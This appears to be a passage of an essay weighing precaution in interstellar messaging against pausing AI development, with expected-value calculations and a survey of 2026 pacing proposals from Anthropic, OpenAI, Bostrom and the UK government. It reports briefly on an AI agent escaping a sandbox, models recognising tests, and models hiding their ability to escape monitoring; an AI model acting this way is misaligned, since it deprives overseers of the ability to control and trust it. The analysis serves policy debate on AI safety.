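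The seriousness of the objection depends on the value of a good reply. If a good reply were worth +100 instead of +10, sending now would be worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100, or 90, and even perfect knowledge would add only 5. Waiting would then rarely make sense. But a good reply could be that valuable only if the helpers can save us and are close enough to answer in time. A reply from 2,500 light years away can't help with any danger we face this century. The possible harm has no such time limit, since an attack in 5,000 years would still harm people.

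The risks of silence are therefore real but probably small over the next few decades, so they are a stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a delay. Haramia adds that people don't lose every chance of good contact while they wait, because radar and other signals keep leaving Earth. That is true, but she also argues that messages may be much more noticeable than other signals. If they are, a delay gives up some chance of a reply.

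The weak form of the principle would support easy measures without requiring anyone to prove that METI is safe. Senders could announce their plans in advance, ask for outside comment and avoid using the strongest transmitters for now. Cooper complains that the senders of one message kept it secret for a month. Publishing the plan first would have taken them almost no effort.

Supporters of METI worry that any delay would become permanent. Cooper reports Shostak's view that every conference on the risks would end by advising against transmission, because some risk always remains. Haqq-Misra makes the related point that if only a detection can settle the question, a ban that lasts until people know more may never end, because the search may never succeed. This is a good reason to decide in advance what would end a delay. It could end after a set number of years, or once telescopes have surveyed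 the planets within a certain distance.

### The rules in 2026

The main rules come from the International Academy of Astronautics, an independent body of space experts. Its declaration of 1 June 2026 says that once a signal is confirmed, researchers should cooperate with consultations through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, and that "no reply should be sent" until those have finished. A footnote excludes messages sent before any detection as a "separate and distinct subject", so under these rules anyone can send such messages without consultation.

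Being stricter about replies makes some sense. After a detection, a message is far more likely to be received, so more is at stake. But people would also know more by then. An unprompted message carries a smaller risk, but the sender knows less about that risk, and the declaration leaves the sender to judge whether to take it.

*SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) traces the post-detection rules back to a voluntary declaration of 1989. A draft on sending communications followed in 1995, and the academy presented both documents to the United Nations committee on outer space in 2000. In a letter published by Centauri Dreams in 2017, nine critics of METI, including Brin, Benford and Michael Michaud, wrote that they had wanted a second agreement, under which people would consult before sending any powerful message, but that the attempt failed because SETI researchers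 disagreed about METI itself. When the United Nations received the proposal, it "noted the report and filed it".

The academy shortened its declaration in 2010 and began the latest revision in 2022. The clause on replies was in dispute for much of that revision. Garrett and colleagues report that the clause was stronger in the 2024 draft than in the 2010 version, and that a draft of August 2025 was milder. The sentence against replying before consultation had returned by September and stayed in the final text.

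The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Astronomy-based Search* (2026), a press release about the revised declaration, describes a "No Reply" consensus and reports that more than 350 researchers and practitioners were involved in the revision. Garrett and colleagues report that they invited more than 350 people to comment on the August draft and received 30 responses, most of them favourable. That is reasonable support for a voluntary code, but little evidence of what the field as a whole thinks, let alone the public. The drafters also decided not to ask institutions to sign the declaration, so it binds nobody.

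Denning, who helped to write the declaration, made a broader case for caution in a March 2026 talk, which *What Happens After First Contact?* (Blue Marble Space and Lau, 2026) summarises. She argued that archaeologists learn to resist making up stories about people they can't interview, and that SETI researchers face the same temptation with even less evidence. Their guesses can do harm, she said, because people will interpret a real discovery through them. She also asked at what point searching for another society becomes surveillance.

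Her talk was about speculation and the handling of a discovery, not about whether to transmit, but it applies to messaging in one respect. People who send a message, or refuse to, usually picture the recipient as something like a wise teacher or a conqueror. If that picture is a story, a value for M based on it is no more reliable than the story, however precise the value is.

A rule for unprompted messages doesn't have to depend on predictions about advanced civilisations. It could exempt any message that would be fainter at its target than the signals already leaving Earth, since such a message would add little risk. For stronger messages, it could require the sender to publish the plan and win a majority vote in a broadly representative body where no member has a veto. It could also set a date for reviewing the limit, so that people who want to transmit know when they can make their case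 again.

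## Deciding how far to hold back AI development

People deciding how far to hold back AI development can gather much more evidence before acting than people who want to send a message to other stars, but they may also lose far more by waiting.

| | Sending a message | Building more capable AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing first | Nobody can try a message out on its recipients | Developers can test a model before releasing it, though it may recognise the tests |
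| New evidence | May take decades or millennia | Arrives every year, with each new model |
| Rivals | Few people control a strong enough transmitter, and they gain little by being first | Several companies and at least two countries are competing |
| Benefits lost by waiting | Probably small over the next few decades | Possibly large, including cures for people who are ill now |
| Undoing a step | Nobody can call a signal back | A company can withdraw a model, but not copies that others have downloaded or stolen |

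Unlike sending a message, developing AI takes many steps. A company trains a model, tests it, lets its own staff use it, releases it, and may then use it to help build the next one. People can hold back at any of these steps and can reverse some of them. But a superintelligence that had escaped human control might be as hard to recall as a radio signal, and nobody knows in advance which step is the last one that people can undo.

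### What a pause is worth when rivals continue

We can apply the waiting calculation for messages to AI, using the same invented figures: +10 for a good outcome, −100 for a disaster, a 5 per cent chance of disaster, and a loss of 1 if a good outcome is delayed. Building the machine now is then worth 4.5, and pausing is worth 3.55 + 5q, where q is the chance that people learn during the pause whether the machine would be safe. Pausing is better if q is above 0.19.

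That leaves out rivals. Let s be the chance that a less careful developer builds the machine during the pause, and suppose that in this developer's hands the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, which makes the outcome worth −1. Pausing is then worth

(1 − s) × (3.55 + 5q) − s.

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a more dangerous machine. The chance of disaster is 10 per cent if the careful developer builds it and 20 per cent if the rival does.

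| Chance that the rival builds it during the pause | Pausing is better if (5% risk, rival 10%) | Pausing is better if (10% risk, rival 20%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | q is above 0.19 | always |
| 10% | q is above 0.31 | q is above 0.03 |
| 20% | q is above 0.47 | q is above 0.22 |
| 40% | q is above 0.92 | q is above 0.78 |
| 50% | never | never |

With the more dangerous machine, building now is worth −1, so everyone would be better off if nobody built it. Yet a careful developer who thinks the rival has an even chance of building it first should still go ahead, because the rival's version is worth −12. An agreement that also binds the rival would remove this reason to race.

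Rivals change the answer only if they are more dangerous than the company deciding whether to pause. If a rival would be just as careful, humanity loses nothing when the rival builds the machine first, and the threshold for q stays at 0.19 however likely that is. Only the company that paused loses money and prestige. So a company that says it is refusing to pause for humanity's sake, because of its rivals, is claiming that they are more dangerous than it is. Every company can believe this about the others, but they can't all be right. As long as each decides alone, the most optimistic one determines how fast development goes, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse.

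During a pause, people can also make the machine safer, which they can't do with aliens. Suppose that safety research during the pause halves the chance of disaster from 5 to 2.5 per cent, and that people learn nothing else. Pausing is then worth 0.975 × 9 − 0.025 × 100, or about 6.3. That is better than building now as long as the less careful rival has less than about a 24 per cent chance of going first.

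### A ban for those who are sure of disaster

Yudkowsky and Soares, who are almost certain that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure it needs, and research into better AI algorithms. In their 2025 book, they suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than about eight of the most advanced 2024 chips without international monitoring, and that governments should be ready to use force to uphold the ban. The treaty they propose has no end date, but Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

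If they are right about the danger, the argument from rivals becomes very weak. Suppose the chance of disaster is 95 per cent for a careful developer and 99 per cent for a careless one. With the same values as before, building now is worth −94.5 and being overtaken is worth −98.9. Pausing is therefore better unless the chance that a rival will go ahead is at least about 96 per cent. If every government accepted the forecast, each would have the same reason to stop, and a treaty would be in each one's interest.

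The main objection is that the forecast is far too uncertain to justify the policy. Yudkowsky and Soares describe extinction as an easy call, but their argument depends on how training shapes a machine's goals, which nobody has established. Governments that disagree about the danger won't see a treaty as in their interest. Enforcement is also risky, because an attack on a nuclear power's data centre could start a war. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 or 10 per cent would have to weigh the risk of war much more carefully than someone who puts it at 99 per cent.

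The case for a long ban also relies on a forecast that nobody will find a way to make superintelligence safe any time soon. Yudkowsky and Soares have more reason to be confident that the problem is unsolved today than that it will stay unsolved for decades.

### Waiting because nobody knows

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last only until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it. People can therefore sign the statement without predicting disaster, as long as they think nobody can yet show superintelligence to be safe.

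Supporters of making developers show that a superintelligence is safe enough before they build it can point to how medicines are regulated. A company has to show that a new drug is safe enough before selling it, and nobody has to prove that the drug would kill people to keep it off the market. The case for this rule is stronger for superintelligence in one way, because a patient can refuse a drug but nobody could opt out of living in a world with a superintelligence.

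The comparison is also weak because companies can test a drug on a small number of volunteers before regulators approve it. Nobody can expose a few volunteers to a superintelligence and keep everyone else out of its reach, so it isn't clear what evidence could lead scientists to agree. If none could, a temporary prohibition would become permanent. The prohibition, like the strong precautionary principle, would also fail to account for the harm that delay might do.

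The statement's supporters do rely on one forecast, that people will notice when a company is about to build superintelligence. Noticing may be difficult, because definitions of superintelligence differ and a company might reach that level before anyone had tested for it. A ban on training runs above a certain size would be easier to check, but it would stop some harmless systems and miss dangerous ones that need less computing.

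### Resilience instead of limits

Narayanan and Kapoor also start from our ignorance of the future but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because people and organisations had to adapt to them. They expect the same of AI. Since nobody can say which harms will come, they want governments to invest in resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Examples include better defences against cyberattacks, rules for reporting incidents, and protection for employees who reveal dangers.

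These measures would be worth having under many forecasts, including some in which AI turns out mostly harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that strict limits could leave AI in the hands of a few companies. A failure at any one of them could then do a great deal of damage, and everyone else would have less experience defending themselves.

But resilience is of little use against a disaster that nobody recovers from. A hospital can restore its records after an attack, but if people permanently lost control of their future, nobody could repair the damage. So Narayanan and Kapoor also have to forecast that AI will change things slowly enough for people to notice failures and respond.

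That forecast is reasonable for hospitals and banks, which take years to adopt new software, but much less secure for AI companies, which can start using a model the day they finish training it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as having begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. Research may still have slow steps, such as waiting for computers to finish large experiments, but slow adoption elsewhere in the economy wouldn't hold it back.

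### Counting the lives that delay would cost

Bostrom defends moving fairly quickly. He rejects the comparison of developing superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, and compares it instead to having a risky operation for severe heart disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing if it goes well.

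His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live for about another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

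(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x can be as high as 97 per cent. The benefits don't have to be so extreme for the model to accept large risks. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research lowers the risk. If they wait another year, they live through that year and face a lower risk afterwards, but about one person in 40 dies before superintelligence arrives. With Bostrom's figures, the gains and losses from waiting balance when

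1 + 1,400 × r × P = 35 × (1 − P),

where P is the remaining risk and r is the rate at which it falls. For a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105 and P comes to 19 per cent. The best plan is then to wait until the risk has dropped to that level.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% | If it starts at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
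| 1% | None | None | 26 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.7 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is short when safety research is very fast, because the needed work is soon done, but it can also be short when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. In many of the cases Bostrom considers, he favours developing advanced AI quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

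These results also depend on progress in ordinary medicine. If other treatments raised the average person's remaining life to 200 years, people would lose much less by waiting. The best delay for a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year would then rise from 8 months to about 16 years.

Bostrom's largest omission is future generations, because he counts only people who are alive now and leaves the interests of those not yet born to later work. For someone who counts future generations, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, and a long delay can be worthwhile even if it lowers the risk only slightly. In a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that deciding which timetable is best overall would require considering other important factors.

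Unlike the heart patient, whoever launches a superintelligence also chooses for everybody else. The 1,400 years are a forecast that depends on the superintelligence having the right goals and its owners sharing the results. The model accounts for the risk of wrong goals through x, but not for the possibility that a superintelligence leaves people alive and gives most of them nothing.

### Limits that follow measured ability

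Another approach is to decide in advance which safeguards a developer must have before its models pass certain levels of ability. People then only have to forecast what the next model might do and test whether their safeguards can cope with it. They don't have to predict when a model will reach a level, or whether superintelligence would be friendly. Past forecasts support this approach, since people have predicted some AI test scores well a year ahead but have done badly over longer periods.

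Such limits are only as reliable as the measurements they depend on. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the abilities that could speed up AI research are becoming harder to measure. A limit based on a test stops working once models can do nearly everything in the test.

Outside inspectors can help, but they may not be able to show the public their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an inspection of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers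 at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. So even people with unusual access could not easily tell how close a company was to a dangerous level.

Anthropic proposes to publish three measurements: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These would make a change of pace easier to see, but deciding how much automation is too much would still require a forecast of what would happen beyond that point.

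### Anthropic's training delay

Amodei favours measured limits on AI development and a slower pace. He considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits would be great, and he believes people can build it safely. But he thinks AI companies have reached the most dangerous stage of development and should slow down enough to get through it.

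He suggests laws with five elements: risk assessments, outside tests and audits, inspectors who work inside companies with roughly the access of an employee, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. For the speed limit, he suggests that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the abilities of later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

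Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. The delay is mainly meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. Amodei says no incident prompted it. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

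The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, expects the delay to set back progress by much less than its length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The delay stops one training run but not the rest of the company's research, so researchers can keep finding better methods to use when the run starts.

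Waiting periods have a larger effect in the same model because they slow the research itself. Lifland gives estimates for two milestones, an AI that can fully automate AI research and one that can do nearly all office work.

| Restraint | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated office work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

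These forecasts are medians with wide ranges, and they come from a model of how AI speeds up its own development, a process with no precedent. The figures for the longer wait generously assume that it applies to every small improvement in an AI model. The comparison between the two kinds of restraint is probably more reliable than the number of days.

A training delay can be worthwhile even if it barely slows progress. Better security could stop a thief from copying the model, no matter when dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic also gains practice in holding back, and other companies can see that it held back. But a six-week delay by one company gives the rest of the world hardly any extra time to prepare.

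Amodei relies on two forecasts, that AI may soon be able to build its successors without people and that careful work can make the risks very small. He doesn't need to know when superintelligence will arrive or what it would want. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts the second forecast without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doesn't think this level of care would be nearly enough for superintelligence.

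Unlike Amodei, Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. The American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks is needed, so he thinks the two countries probably have to agree to slow down.

He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, he would resume, but as slowly as possible without falling behind. In the invented calculation above, pausing and negotiating is an attempt to lower s before deciding how long to wait. The attempt could fail if China used the pause to catch up, though Lifland's plan to resume limits that danger.

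Amodei and Lifland could agree about the danger of superintelligence today and still disagree about policy, because they expect safety research to progress at different speeds. The speed of that research depends on discoveries, which are especially hard to predict. A pause with regular reviews would require less confidence in either man's estimate, since people could shorten or extend the pause as they saw how the research went.

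### OpenAI's yardstick

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, want AI companies to share "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

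*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that careful companies will fall behind without shared rules. OpenAI gives itself as an example. It stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, and it says this pause came "at a real competitive cost".

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one small piece at a time and gives a probability to each piece that might come next. If the pieces that actually came next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

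log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n.

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 25 per cent would score 1.39, and one that always gave it 50 per cent would score 0.69.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He thinks most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large amount of text. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he reports a score of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as in the formula above, the typical probability that OpenAI's models gave to the right piece rose from about 37 to 47 per cent,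 and the next stage would begin at around 50 per cent.

A limit on perplexity relies on the forecast that dangerous abilities will keep appearing at predictable levels of perplexity, though it requires no forecast of dates or of what a superintelligence would want. A few past models fit that pattern, but nobody knew beforehand that important mathematical results would start at 0.76, and nobody has seen what a model can do at 0.68.

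Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, doubts that perplexity is enough on its own. He calls it an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and he published Anthropic's own figures in response to Pachocki's. But perplexity measures only pretraining. It isn't affected by reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well.

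凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures that Kaplan uses. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining score, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining score than o3 but scored lower on overall ability, with 137 to o3's 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

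He also thinks companies could cheat with almost no sacrifice, by changing the training so that the score gets worse while the model stays just as able. Even honest companies would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to give models unintended aims. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning exercises for its models, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds a concern from Kaplan's reply that companies could use the time they gain to find better training methods.

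Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), three researchers at the AI Futures Project, had raised similar problems two days earlier in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. In their simple example of cheating, a developer builds a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Because the model assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, its perplexity is infinite. Inspectors would easily catch this, but they might miss subtler tricks.

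They also worry that companies would keep discovering better methods they couldn't use during a limit, and that once it ended they could catch up very quickly, perhaps to where they would have been without it. A thief or a company that broke the rules could catch up just as quickly while the limit still applied. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further reinforcement learning could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

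They support the proposal anyway, because a limit that covers only part of the problem still slows progress, and companies that accept one limit could add others later. This seems right as long as people don't decide that the first limit is enough. Pachocki proposed using perplexity together with other measurements, and he acknowledged that perplexity doesn't measure progress made after pretraining.

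Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers people worry about, so linking them to harm takes less forecasting. But they may be harder to measure accurately, because a model that was very good at escaping monitoring might also be good at hiding that ability in a test. A model has much less chance to disguise how well it predicts text, unless its developers help.

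Altman and Brockman say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they haven't chosen its level. They also haven't named anyone to check that companies comply, or a penalty for those that don't. Downes concludes that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That is fair so far, but the proposal could become a real restraint if somebody filled in those details.

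### The British call for lasting control

On the day that Amodei announced his delay and OpenAI published its principles, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
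- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- the public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands.

Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement, which Burnham calls the Manchester Compact, on these.

Burnham's urgency comes from his forecast, made after talking to AI companies and the government's AI Security Institute, that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction, in ways that people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.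 This view is about what people can show today, so it is easier to defend than a prediction that those methods will fail.

Supporting the principle itself requires even less forecasting. Someone can support it without knowing whether a superintelligence would be hostile, because a friendly machine that people couldn't correct would also violate it. The principle is mostly a value judgment that people should keep governing themselves even if a machine might do it better. Anyone who expected machines to become much wiser and kinder than people might object to the word "always", because it would prevent people from ever choosing to hand over control.

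The more pressing difficulty for now is defining control. A person who approves hundreds of a machine's decisions a day without understanding them has only nominal control. The four guardrails don't specify how much understanding is enough, or what a company must do when it can't provide that much. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these could provide a test for control.

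There may not be much time to agree on one. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in AI training methods as early as 2027, the year Britain hopes to conclude the compact.
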